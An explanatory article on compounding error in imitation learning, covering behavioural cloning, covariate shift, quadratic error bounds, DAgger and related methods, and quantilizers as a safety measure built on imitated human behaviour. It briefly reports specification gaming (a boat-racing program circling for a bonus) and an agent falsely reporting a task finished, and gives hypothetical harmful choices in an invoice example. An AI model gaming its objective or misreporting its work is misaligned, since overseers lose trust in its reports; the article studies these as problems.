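# Compounding error and state drift when a model imitates human behaviour over many steps

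## Background: copying a person's actions, and choosing among the copied actions

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task only from recordings of someone else doing it, with no score for its own attempts. Engineers have used the method for self-driving cars, robot arms, helicopter flight and video games, and a language model that predicts the next word of human text is also an imitation learner. The simplest version trains the system to predict what the person did in each recorded situation, treating each decision separately. Over a long task, this ignores how the system's own actions change the situations it faces later. A related kind of agent, the quantilizer, chooses at random among the better actions a person might plausibly have taken. When a quantilizer chooses from a learned copy of human behaviour, any fault in the copy also affects its choices.

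### States, actions and runs

For example, an assistant program might pay a company's supplier invoices at the end of each month. Its developer recorded accounts clerks doing the job and trained the program to imitate them. The clerks open emails, copy amounts into a spreadsheet, compare them with purchase orders, query any that disagree, and send a payment list to the bank.

The *state* is the condition of everything the task touches at a given moment. For programs that operate a desktop computer, *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts files, application databases and the user interface as the state, and clicks, typing and commands as the *actions*. The program sees only a screenshot, so part of the state can be wrong without the error being visible. The *horizon*, written T, is the number of decisions in one run of the task. *CUA-Recovery* notes that a recent benchmark, OSWorld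 2.0, raised the typical computer task from about 30 tool calls to more than 300, so T = 300 is a fair guess for the invoice task.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The clerks have one, though nobody has ever written it down. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set out formally how a policy π produces a whole *run*, also called a trajectory. The environment supplies a starting state s₁. The policy draws an action a₁ with probability π(a₁|s₁), the environment moves to a new state s₂ with probability P(s₂|s₁,a₁), and this repeats until T decisions have passed. The probability of the run is the product of all these terms:

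P(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × …

Changing the policy alters only the π terms, but each action affects the next state, so it also changes which states come up later. A policy's *state distribution* is how often each state comes up when that policy is acting, so it depends on the policy as well as the task. A clerk who files invoices as they arrive rarely faces a mailbox with two hundred unread messages, but a policy that skips the filing will face one every month.

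### Behavioural cloning and covariate shift

*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the action the human took in each recorded state. The usual penalty is *log loss*, log(1/p), where p is the probability the policy gave to the recorded action. If the policy gave the clerk's actual click a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. Training aims to minimise the average penalty over all the recorded steps, and the resulting policy is the *imitator*. Foster and colleagues call cloning the dominant approach where a learner has only recordings. Many computer-use agents also start this way, from human demonstrations or scripted runs, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026).

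The average in that procedure is taken over the states the clerks visited, but the imitator's performance depends on how it acts in the states it visits itself. *Covariate shift* is the difference between these two distributions of states. Ordinary supervised learning does not create this shift, because a network that misreads one scanned invoice still receives the next scan unchanged. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation breaks the usual assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution, because the learned policy influences its own later inputs. They used this to derive a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the horizon.

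Suppose an imitator picks a wrong action 1% of the time in states like those on record. If the errors are independent, its chance of making 300 decisions without an error is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Nearly every run will therefore contain a mistake, and the outcome depends on what the imitator does afterwards. For example, at step 40 it might copy a total from last year's folder, leaving a spreadsheet that mixes two years. The recordings contain some repairs, but only of mistakes the clerks made. If no clerk ever continued from a sheet like this one, nothing in the training data determines what the imitator does next.

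In office tasks on a computer, such an error can stay in the files unnoticed for a long time while later steps build on it. Hu and colleagues examined 619 failed runs by six agents and traced each failure back to the action that caused it. In 78.1% of cases the error surfaced three or more steps after that action, and the median delay was 17 steps. In one run an agent failed to open a customer's order history at step 3, but the error surfaced only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. The researchers then had agents take over partway through failed runs without telling them that anything was wrong. No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors at any of the six takeover points. The agents were trained with several methods, so these figures do not isolate the effect of cloning.

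### An early case: ALVINN

Engineers met the problem in road-following vehicles in the late 1980s. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau trained the first version on simulated road images. These images were slow to make, and their differences from real roads often made the network drive badly. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau therefore trained the network on a person's driving instead. The input was the current camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, and the target was the person's steering direction at that moment.

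Pomerleau recognised that a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the training data contain no examples of the van out of position or being steered back. When the network drives, it will sometimes stray and need to make those missing corrections. Long straight stretches caused a separate problem, because training on a run of near-identical images could make the network forget how to take curves.

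He generated the missing states with software. It shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right in quarter-metre steps, as if the van had been up to 1.75 metres off line, and corrected the steering direction for each of the 14 new images to match. The network trained on a rolling set of 200 images and needed about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour. It then drove on stretches of road it had not seen, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

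Pomerleau's method works because geometry let him compute what the road would look like from a metre to the left, and which way to steer from there. It is hard to think of an equally simple rule for generating every plausible wrong version of a correct spreadsheet, along with the repair for each. Where no such rule exists, a person has to supply the answers. In dataset aggregation (DAgger), an expert does this by labelling the states that the learner reached.

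Driving systems trained by imitation still have this problem. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), which describes NVIDIA's DAVE-2 steering network, reports that recordings of the human driver were not sufficient by themselves, so the training data also included shifted and rotated views, much as Pomerleau's had. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that cloning human driving logs remains the dominant way to train systems that go straight from sensors to a driving plan. It adds that such policies are brittle outside the states of normal human driving, and that more logs alone will not fix this.

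*KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a table game in which each player moves a peg to strike a ball, illustrates the gap between predicting and acting. A policy cloned from 80,000 steps of human play tracked the ball properly, but its peg ended up against the walls of the board, where the human players' pegs did not go. One collision was enough to push the peg into a region without examples, from which the policy could not recover. The researchers then repeated the training on synthetic demonstrations, from 80,000 steps up to 5 million. The share of variation in the expert's moves that the policy could predict, on expert states held out of training, rose from 0.44 to 0.67. Judged by that score alone, the policy was steadily improving, but the gap in actual play stayed flat. The researchers describe this as consistent with compounding error, a suitably cautious claim given that they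 tested one small network in one game.

### The quantilizer and its one-decision bound

A perfect imitator would do the invoices as well as the clerks and no better. To get better results, a designer can add a utility estimate, a score for how good each action is likely to be, and have the system favour actions with high scores. The risk is that the estimate scores some bad actions too highly, and that a system which always takes the top-scoring action will choose them. Carey (2019) collects examples in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, including a boat-racing program that circled endlessly to hit one bonus instead of finishing the race.

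Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a middle course between imitation and maximization while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with advanced AI. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* of trusted actions. It ranks the actions by estimated utility, keeps the best fraction q of the base distribution, and samples at random from that fraction. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that chooses only among actions in the base distribution.

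Suppose an invoice is £40 above its purchase order. The table gives invented figures for what clerks do in that state, a utility estimate that rewards closing invoices quickly, and the behaviour of a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

| Action | Clerks (base) | Estimated utility | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the query and mark as paid | 0.2% | 10 | 2% | £5,000 |
| Approve the higher amount unasked | 2.8% | 9 | 28% | £50 |
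| Phone the supplier | 10% | 7 | 70% | 0 |
| Email the supplier | 45% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass it to the manager | 42% | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The quantilizer works down the ranking until it has collected 10% of the clerks' probability. The top two rows supply 3%, and the remaining 7% comes from the phone calls. It then divides each share by 0.1 so that they add up to one. Its average estimated utility is 7.6, compared with about 4.5 for the clerks. A maximizer would delete the query every time, for an estimated utility of 10.

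Write p(a) for the base probability of an action and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. An action that lies wholly inside the kept fraction has Q(a) = p(a)/q. An action outside it has Q(a) = 0. The one on the boundary, here the phone call, contributes only part of its probability and so gets less than p(a)/q. For every action, then,

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

The likelihood ratio between quantilizer and base, meaning how many times more probable an action is under one than under the other, never exceeds 1/q. Now let C(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by C(a) and adding up over all actions gives

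Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)C(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base's, or ten times when q = 0.1. In the table, the clerks cost the firm an average of £11.40 per disputed invoice. The quantilizer costs £114, exactly the limit, because all the harm lies in the two top-scoring rows. The maximizer costs £5,000. The same bound applies to rare disasters. If clerks do something ruinous in one in a million such decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer does it in at most one in 100,000.

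The result is attractive mainly because the designer need not know what C is. It holds for every non-negative cost, including those nobody thought to put into the utility estimate. According to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way. Intuitively, if no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as before, the best strategy is to raise the highest-ranked action to that limit, then the next, until the probabilities add up to one.

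The guarantee depends, however, on costs never being negative. Emailing the supplier, which the quantilizer in the table no longer does, may have a benefit that the estimate ignores, such as leaving a written record. Carey's version of the theorem allows for hidden benefits if they have an upper limit. If the clerks' hidden losses average at most k, and no hidden benefit exceeds c, then the quantilizer's hidden losses average at most k/q + c(1−q)/q. For q = 0.1 that is 10k + 9c, so the guarantee weakens quickly as c grows. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

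### Why people supply the base, and why a copy stands in for them

The bound is relative to the base distribution, so it gives little protection if that distribution is dangerous. MIRI's summary stresses how much depends on the choice of distribution. Human behaviour is the usual proposal because people seldom take the bizarre actions that a flawed utility estimate can reward. *When to use quantilization* argues that someone writing down a goal may forget to mention many possible failures, but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. The people being copied need not be good at their job for this to work. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the trusted people avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue.

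But nobody can look up p(a) for a clerk, because the recordings hold one action per state, and a full office state, with every file and message in its exact condition, will almost never occur twice. Finding the best tenth of what clerks would do here therefore takes an imitator, a model that assigns probabilities to actions in states it has not seen. Carey ran into this in experiments with two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game. He had several hundred to several thousand human runs of each but not the distribution behind them, so he trained his quantilizers by behavioural cloning. He warned that sampling error and imperfect training could both undermine the theoretical guarantee. In the pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Large language models have the same structure. Cohen and colleagues describe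 developers tuning them for reward while holding them close to a purely predictive base policy.

Suppose the base probabilities in the table come from the imitator instead of the clerks, and the mixed-up spreadsheet has put the imitator in a state that no clerk was recorded in. The imitator might give "delete the query" a probability of 5%, where a clerk would give it 0.2%. A 0.1-quantilizer could then delete the query half the time. That is within its limit of ten times the base probability, but it is 250 times as likely as a clerk to do the damage.

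The assistant's behaviour over 300 decisions therefore depends on how far the imitator drifts from the clerks as its own actions change the states it encounters. It also depends on how far the quantilizer drifts from the imitator over those decisions, since at each one the quantilizer can make an action up to 1/q times as likely as the imitator would.

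## The view that small errors grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell proved the best-known bound on how far an imitator drifts. If the imitator errs at a rate ε on the states that the human visits, then over T decisions its total loss exceeds the human's by at most T²ε. Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple the extra loss. Researchers still start from this result. Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, warns that methods which learn only from fixed recordings can compound errors quadratically. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) cites covariate shift as the reason to let a learner practise in the environment during training.

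### The chance of a first mistake

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the theorem for tasks where each step costs between 0 and 1. In the simplest case the human has one right action in each state. The rate ε is the probability that the imitator picks a different action, averaged over the states the human visits. Write J for the expected total cost of a run. Then

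J(imitator) ≤ J(human) + T²ε.

To see why, suppose a clerk and the imitator work through the same month, receiving the same emails and using software that responds in the same way.

1. Until the imitator first departs from the clerk's action, both are in the same states and pay the same costs.
2. Let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the imitator's error rates on the states that clerks are in at step 1, step 2 and so on. The chance that the first departure comes at step t is at most εₜ.
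3. The chance of a departure at or before step t is therefore at most ε₁ + … + εₜ. The T rates average ε, so this sum never exceeds Tε.
4. After a departure, the argument assumes nothing about what the imitator does. At worst it pays 1 at every step where the clerk would have paid 0. The expected extra cost at step t is then at most the chance of a departure by that step, which is at most Tε.
5. There are T steps, so the total is at most T × Tε = T²ε.

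A classifier that labels T separate photographs with an error rate of ε makes Tε mistakes on average. The second factor of T appears because one mistake may spoil every later step.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal version of the argument that is easy to calculate. If the error rate is ε at every step, the first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If the imitator never recovers, it loses all T−t+1 steps from t to the horizon T. The table adds up these losses for an imitator that is right 99.9% of the time (ε = 0.001).

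| Horizon T | Chance of at least one mistake | Expected loss if every mistake is permanent | Bound T²ε | Most a run can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 300 | 26% | 41 | 90 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At T = 100 the bound limits the loss to 10 out of a possible 100, which is useful. Once T reaches 1/ε, here 1,000, the bound is no longer informative because it is at least as large as the maximum possible loss. To keep the bound below a tenth of that maximum over the 300 decisions of the invoice task, the imitator would have to err less than once in 3,000 decisions. On short tasks the expected loss is about half the bound, because a mistake falls on average halfway through the run.

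Real clerks often have more than one reasonable action in a given state. With a disputed invoice, some email the supplier and others pass it to the manager, so an imitator that chooses one when the recorded clerk chose the other has not necessarily made an error. When the human's actions vary in this way, Rajaraman and colleagues measure ε by total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move between actions to turn the imitator's distribution into the human's. If clerks email the supplier 45% of the time and pass the invoice to the manager 42% of the time, and the imitator does so 40% and 47% of the time, the distance is 0.05. Over T steps, the imitator's performance still falls short of the human's by at most order T²ε.

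Counting errors this way works for clicks and menu choices but is of little use for steering angles or motor forces, because an imitator will be slightly off at almost every step and ε will be close to 1. In such continuous tasks, deviations can even grow exponentially with the horizon.

### When the total cost has a cap

The square depends partly on how one counts the cost. Suppose that no run can cost more than R in total, however badly it goes. Runs without a departure cost the same as the human's, and runs with one cost at most R more. Since the chance of any departure is at most Tε,

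J(imitator) ≤ J(human) + RTε.

If the month's work either succeeds or fails, then R = 1, and over 300 decisions at ε = 0.001 the imitator fails in at most 30 more months out of 100 than a clerk. If the worst outcome is a £40,000 loss from a wrong payment list, the expected extra loss is at most £12,000. Both limits grow in proportion to T, because a longer task gives the imitator more chances to make a mistake but doesn't increase the damage a ruined run can do.

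When each step can add up to 1 to the total loss, the cap is R = T and the bound is again T²ε. One factor of T reflects the number of chances to go wrong, and the other reflects the larger loss possible in a longer run. As a share of the worst possible loss, the bound is Tε in either case, so capping the total loss does not make a long task safe. At T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, for example, the bound on the extra chance of failure is 100%. The remaining factor of T comes from adding up a separate chance of error for each step. In horizon-free analyses, researchers try to remove it by measuring the imitator's error over whole runs.

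### A task with no way back

A task with only three states can have an extra cost of exactly T²ε. Suppose accounting software opens each month on a screen with two buttons, "post invoices" and "close the month". Posting leads to an ordinary working state, where every step has cost 0. Closing the month permanently locks the ledger, so the program can no longer pay anyone. That wrong click has cost 1, as does each of the T−1 steps after it.

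The clerks always click "post invoices". In a run they see the opening screen once and the working state T−1 times, and they never see the locked ledger. An imitator that clicks the wrong button on the opening screen with probability Tε, and makes no mistakes in the working state, has an average error rate of Tε/T = ε over the clerks' T states. With probability Tε it loses all T steps, so its expected loss is T²ε. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, it locks the ledger in one month out of ten and loses 100 each time, an average of 10 per month.

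Ross and Bagnell's own example has the same arithmetic. As Ross and colleagues report it, the imitator's cost is (1−εT) times the human's cost, plus T²ε, because the imitator matches the human with probability 1−εT and otherwise has a cost of T. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) reaches a similar result for tasks with no fixed end, using an example with one starting state and two states that nobody can leave. Costs there are multiplied by γ for each step of delay, and 1/(1−γ) takes the place of the horizon. The worst-case loss grows with the square of this effective horizon, which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

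The loss can grow this way even when mistakes are not permanent. Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 result by Kääriäinen on sequence prediction, for a predictor that is given the correct previous item in training but must use its own previous prediction afterwards. The formula they quote matches a case where each item has two possible values and one error leaves the predictor on the wrong value until another error flips it back. At ε = 0.001, the expected number of wrong items is 4.7 in a sequence of 100 and about 284 in a sequence of 1,000, or about sixty times as many in a sequence ten times as long. Growth slows only on very long sequences, as the share of wrong items approaches one half.

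### What "unanchored" means

Once the ledger is locked, the damage is the same whatever the imitator does. In most tasks, though, the outcome after a mistake depends on the imitator's next actions, which training may do nothing to determine.

Behavioural cloning minimises the average log loss over the recorded steps. If a state never occurs in the recordings, the imitator's probabilities in that state are *unanchored*, meaning they can change without affecting the training loss as long as the probabilities in the recorded states stay the same. For example, given the spreadsheet that mixes two years' totals, one imitator might stop and ask the manager, while another might send the payment list to the bank. If they assign the same probabilities in every recorded state, they have the same training loss. Testing them on further recordings of clerks will not distinguish them either, unless one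 of those clerks happened to work from such a sheet.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* states formally that cloning brings the imitator close to the expert on the expert's distribution of states, with no guarantee outside it. Rajaraman and colleagues write that a learner must play an arbitrary policy in states that were never visited. Their setting treats each state as a separate entry in a table, so nothing learned in one state carries over to another.

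A neural network does apply what it learned from recorded states to new ones. Its probabilities in a new state depend on which recorded states the new one resembles to the network. These probabilities may be sensible, but they may also be systematically wrong. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car approaching a yellow light. In recordings of human driving, the previous action almost always predicts the current one, because a driver who is braking usually goes on braking. A network can therefore reach a low loss by copying the previous action. If it then brakes by mistake, it copies its own braking, and the car stays stuck in a state that no human driver would have entered.

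States that the human rarely visits cause a weaker version of the same problem, because the loss weighs each state by how often it occurs in the recordings. Suppose one state makes up 1 in 100,000 of the clerks' steps. An imitator that is always wrong there adds only 0.00001 to ε. If its own earlier mistakes bring it to that state in 1 step out of 100, it is wrong there on 1% of its steps. Spencer and colleagues describe how hard a task is by the ratio of how often the imitator visits a state to how often the human does. If this ratio is at most C for every state, the imitator's error rate on its own states is at most Cε, and it makes at most TCε mistakes in a run on average. This bound is linear in the horizon T as long as C does not grow with T. In the example C is 1,000, and it is infinite if the imitator reaches a state that the human never visits.

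### The bound, the worst case and the typical case

People who say that imitation errors grow quadratically with the horizon may mean that the quadratic upper bound holds, that some tasks reach it, or that errors in ordinary tasks grow this way. The evidence for these three claims is very different.

The bound is a theorem and applies to every policy, however it was trained. But ε must be the imitator's true error rate on the states the human visits. If the network has memorised its training examples, its error on them can be much lower than ε, so a developer has to estimate ε from recordings kept out of training.

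Some tasks have also been proved to reach the bound, but the imitator in the three-state task errs by construction. A program trained on the clerks' recordings would see the correct first click in the first run and, since every run starts on the same screen, could learn to make only that click there. Rajaraman and colleagues raise this objection to Ross and Bagnell's example, on which behavioural cloning matches the expert exactly after a single demonstration. The example shows that an imitator with error rate ε can be this bad, but not that learning from recordings must produce such an imitator.

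Rajaraman and colleagues then close the gap with a harder construction. They show that for any learning method there is a task with S states on which N recorded runs leave an expected extra cost of at least order ST²/N. In some states the learner has no information about the expert's action or about where its own actions lead, so it has to guess, and the task is built so that wrong guesses compound. Behavioural cloning achieves the same order when the expert is deterministic, so no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Doubling the horizon therefore requires four times as many recorded runs to keep the expected extra cost the same. The lower bound holds even if the learner can consult the expert during its own runs.

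Part of the penalty comes from the learner not knowing how the environment responds to its actions. If the learner knows this exactly and the expert is deterministic, Rajaraman and colleagues give a method that does worse than the expert by at most order ST^(3/2)/N. Unrecoverable states also matter. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) constructs a task with an unrecoverable failure state, where cloning needs a number of recorded runs proportional to the horizon to have an even chance of losing less than half the maximum. These results concern tasks designed to be difficult, in which nothing learned in one state helps in another.

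The evidence that ordinary tasks behave this way is mixed. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer in a racing game from recordings of a person playing. Its errors on held-out recordings were close to its training errors, and a simple linear predictor was adequate for the steering. The car still failed three or four times per lap, and training on more recordings did not fix this. This is good evidence that small errors cascade in practice, since neither memorisation nor a shortage of data explains the failures. It is weaker evidence that errors grow with the square of the horizon, because a car that falls off the road several times in one lap must get back on between falls, so its failures probably add up in proportion to the distance driven.

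Bagnell therefore advises reading T as an *effective* horizon, meaning how long one mistake can propagate, rather than as the number of decisions. If each month's accounts start clean, an error in March cannot reach April. At ε = 0.001, twelve months of 300 decisions each then give a bound of 12 × 90 = 1,080. Treating the year as one run of 3,600 decisions gives 12,960, which exceeds the maximum possible for the year. But a wrong bank detail saved in the supplier file would carry over, so the longer horizon is right for errors like that. Ross and colleagues make a related point with what later work calls recoverability, the most that one wrong action can worsen the outcome if the expert acts from then on.

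Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning did very well on the benchmarks then in common use for imitation learning. In their view, those benchmarks are easy because the set of policies being searched contains the expert's own, so enough data can drive ε, and therefore εT², to zero. They argue that in harder cases, where no available policy matches the expert exactly and the imitator can reach states that the expert never visits, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case without further access to the expert.

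The invoice assistant appears to meet both conditions. It sees only a screenshot, while a clerk may remember a phone call or know what is in another folder, so some error is likely to remain however many months of work the developer records. Its mistakes can also produce spreadsheets that no clerk has worked from. How much harm those mistakes do depends on how soon something in the process, such as a reconciliation check or a supplier's complaint, brings the accounts back to a state the clerks would recognise.

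## The view that the human must label the imitator's own states

A developer can fill the gaps in the clerks' recordings by letting the imitator work and asking a clerk what to do in each state it reaches, such as the spreadsheet that mixes two years. Researchers call this *interactive* imitation learning. The best bound on its error grows in proportion to the horizon T, whereas the bound for plain cloning grows with T². The better bound is useful only if a clerk can judge somebody else's half-finished work and if most mistakes can still be repaired.

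### Forward training and SMILe

Ross and Bagnell proposed two interactive methods in the 2010 paper that gave the quadratic bound. *Forward training* learns a separate policy for each step of the run, in order. For the invoice task, the clerk first labels opening screens with the right action, and the developer trains policy 1 on them. The assistant then takes its first step with policy 1, the clerk labels the resulting screens, and the developer trains policy 2 on those. Policy 41 therefore learns from the screens that the first 40 policies produce, including any with mixed-up spreadsheets.

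Each policy acts on the same distribution of states it was trained on, so its error rate does not rise in use. But a task of 300 decisions needs 300 policies and 300 rounds of labelling. Ross and colleagues point out that the developer cannot stop early, because the later steps would have no policy.

*SMILe* (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) produces one policy for all steps by phasing the expert out. At first the expert makes every decision. In each round, the developer trains a new policy on the states that the current mixture reaches, then gives it a small share α of the decisions that the expert was still making. After n rounds, the expert makes (1−α)ⁿ of the decisions, which is about 12% after 20 rounds with α = 0.1. After the last round, the developer removes the expert and scales up the other shares so that they total 100%.

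Ross and Bagnell proved that SMILe's loss grows almost linearly with the number of steps T on some classes of task, but the proof gives each new policy a share of order 1/T² and uses about T² log T rounds, which is tens of thousands for T = 100. The finished policy also picks at random among all the learned policies at every step, so poor policies from early rounds still choose some of the actions.

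### Recoverability

Suppose one of these methods has produced an imitator with error rate ε on the states it reaches itself. How much it loses also depends on *recoverability*, written µ, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost of a run if the expert makes every later decision. If the imitator types a wrong amount that a clerk could fix in one extra step, the mistake adds 1 to the total cost. If it locks the ledger and no clerk can unlock it, the mistake adds 1 for every remaining step.

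Ross and colleagues derive the bound from a series of imaginary handovers. Let the imitator take the first k decisions of a run and the clerk take the rest. At k = 0 the clerk does the whole job, and at k = T the imitator does. Raising k by one changes who takes a single decision. The imitator has taken every decision before that one, so the state is one that the imitator reaches by itself, and the chance that it departs from the clerk's action there is its error rate at that step. A departure adds at most µ, because the clerk acts from then on. Adding up the T changes gives

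J(imitator) ≤ J(human) + µTε.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound for plain cloning was 10. With µ = 1 the new bound is 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundred times smaller. With µ = 10 it is 1, and with µ = 100 it is 10, the same as for plain cloning.

However, the two calculations use the same value of ε for different error rates. In cloning, ε is the error rate on the clerks' states, while here it is the error rate on the imitator's own states. An imitator that errs once in 1,000 decisions on tidy accounts may err far more often on muddled ones. The drop from 10 to 0.1 therefore assumes that labelling has made the imitator as reliable on muddled accounts as on tidy ones.

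### DAgger and the no-regret argument

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger to get this linear bound with a single policy and far fewer rounds. Its simplest form works as follows.

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy do the task, and save every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each saved state. The task does not follow these answers; they serve only as labels.
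4. Add the labelled states to all the data from earlier rounds.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for N rounds, test the policies in fresh runs, and keep the best.

The developer can also let the expert make some of the decisions in step 2, with a probability that shrinks each round. Early policies make many mistakes, so without this help much of the labelling would cover states that a better policy would not reach.

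Each new policy may make mistakes in new states, so it isn't obvious that the loop should work. The proof treats the rounds as a repeated game. In round i the learner commits to a policy, and its loss is that policy's error rate on the states the policy itself reaches. The learner's *regret* is its average loss over all N rounds minus the average loss, on the same states, of the best single policy chosen afterwards. Retraining on all the data so far means playing the policy that would have done best up to now. For a suitable loss function, the regret of this strategy shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/N.

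Let ε_N be the error rate of that best single policy on the states from all the rounds together. The learner's average error on its own states is at most ε_N plus the regret, so at least one of the N policies has an error rate this low on its own states. By the handover argument, that policy's loss is at most µTε_N above the expert's, plus a constant, after about µT rounds (ignoring logarithms). More rounds shrink the constant, which matters here because it could easily exceed 0.1.

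The learner can't keep doing badly on new kinds of trouble, because one policy handles all of them with error ε_N, and the learner's average error approaches that policy's. If no available policy can copy the clerk in the messy states, ε_N stays high, and so does the bound. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that DAgger's bounds depend on the loss achievable at the visited states and do not guarantee performance with finite data. The proof also needs a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and a neural network's training loss generally doesn't have that shape. The human labels only the states the imitator visits, so a quantilizer built on top of the imitator could still reach states without labels.

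### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In the accounting example with a locked ledger, µ equals T, and correction does not help. Once the ledger is locked, a clerk can only wait. If the imitator also waits, its error rate on its own states is still ε, the same as on the clerks' states, and its expected loss is still T²ε. Labels collected after the lock are useless, and the recordings already show the right first click.

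DAgger can favour a disastrous policy because it counts every disagreement with the expert equally. For example, a policy that always locks the ledger at once disagrees with the clerk on only one of the month's 100 decisions, an error rate of 1%. A policy that posts the invoices properly but formats 2% of the cells differently has a higher error rate, even though the first policy loses the whole month's work.

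Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe the same failure for a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert drives straight on, which is very easy to imitate. Their remedy, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), replaces the expert's action with a *cost-to-go*, the total cost from a given step to the end of the run. The learner acts until a random step and tries an action, then the expert finishes the task. The resulting cost becomes the label for that action in that state. The learner trains to choose actions with a low cost-to-go, so a click that ruins the month counts a hundred times as much as one that wastes a step.

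The loss above the expert's is then at most T times the average extra cost-to-go, with no separate factor µ, because the labels already include the later loss a mistake causes. But where the expert has to finish the task by hand to measure the cost-to-go, each run yields only one label. In a 300-step invoice run, a clerk would have to work through about 150 steps on average for each label.

AggreVaTe also has trouble when the expert is much better than any policy the learner can represent. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert drives the short road quickly and safely, so its cost-to-go labels favour that road and the learner takes it. If no policy the learner can represent can stay on the short road, the learner will eventually fall, although it could have driven the long road. The labels give the cost of a mistake if the expert drives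 afterwards, but in use the learner has to keep driving.

### The game experiments of 2010 and 2011

Ross and Bagnell tested their 2010 methods on two video games. The expert was a person for the racing game Super Tux Kart and a planning program for Super Mario Bros. In 2011 Ross and colleagues used the same games to compare DAgger with SMILe and plain cloning.

In Super Tux Kart, a linear controller steered the kart five times a second from a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each of 20 rounds added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. The SMILe policy still fell off the track about twice per lap after all 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. However, the game put the kart back in the middle of the road after each fall, which kept µ small and so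 suited DAgger.

In Super Mario Bros., the planner could see the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner saw only a grid of features around Mario and chose which of four buttons to press. Its score was the distance Mario covered in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Cloned policies often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the planner always jumped well before reaching one and so never demonstrated how to get free. DAgger supplied the missing labels for these states, and its policy covered 2,980 units on average. The average rose slightly, to 3,030, when the planner made a share of the decisions that halved each round, because this kept Mario from spending whole rounds stuck in one place.

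The third test was handwriting recognition on about 6,600 words. The model read each word from left to right, using its guess for one letter to help predict the next. Predicting each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Cloning, which trains with the correct previous letter, gave 83.6%, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The gain may have been modest because the previous guess was only a small part of the input.

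### DAgger for language-model agents

Language-model agents that fix software bugs take dozens of turns, and each turn depends on the whole history so far. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far two agents drift from the stronger model they were cloned from. They ran the agents 50 times on each of ten bugs, used a separate model to turn each history into a vector, and compared the vectors with those from the stronger model's runs. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising steadily. The measure also picks up harmless differences in wording, so it doesn't show how much harm the drift does.

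Lauffer and colleagues let the student model work on a bug for a random number of turns, up to 30, and then had the expert model finish the job. The student trained only on the expert's turns, and only on runs whose final fix passed the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, a 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2% before this training. It solved 36.0% after training on 3,000 runs done entirely by the expert, and 39.0% after training on 961 such runs plus 961 that the expert took over from the student. When it also trained on its own turns, it solved only 31.8%. They state that DAgger's no-regret guarantee is not known to carry over to this method, since only the opening part of each run comes from the student. The filter also discards every run that the expert could not fix, so the student gets no training on the hardest states.

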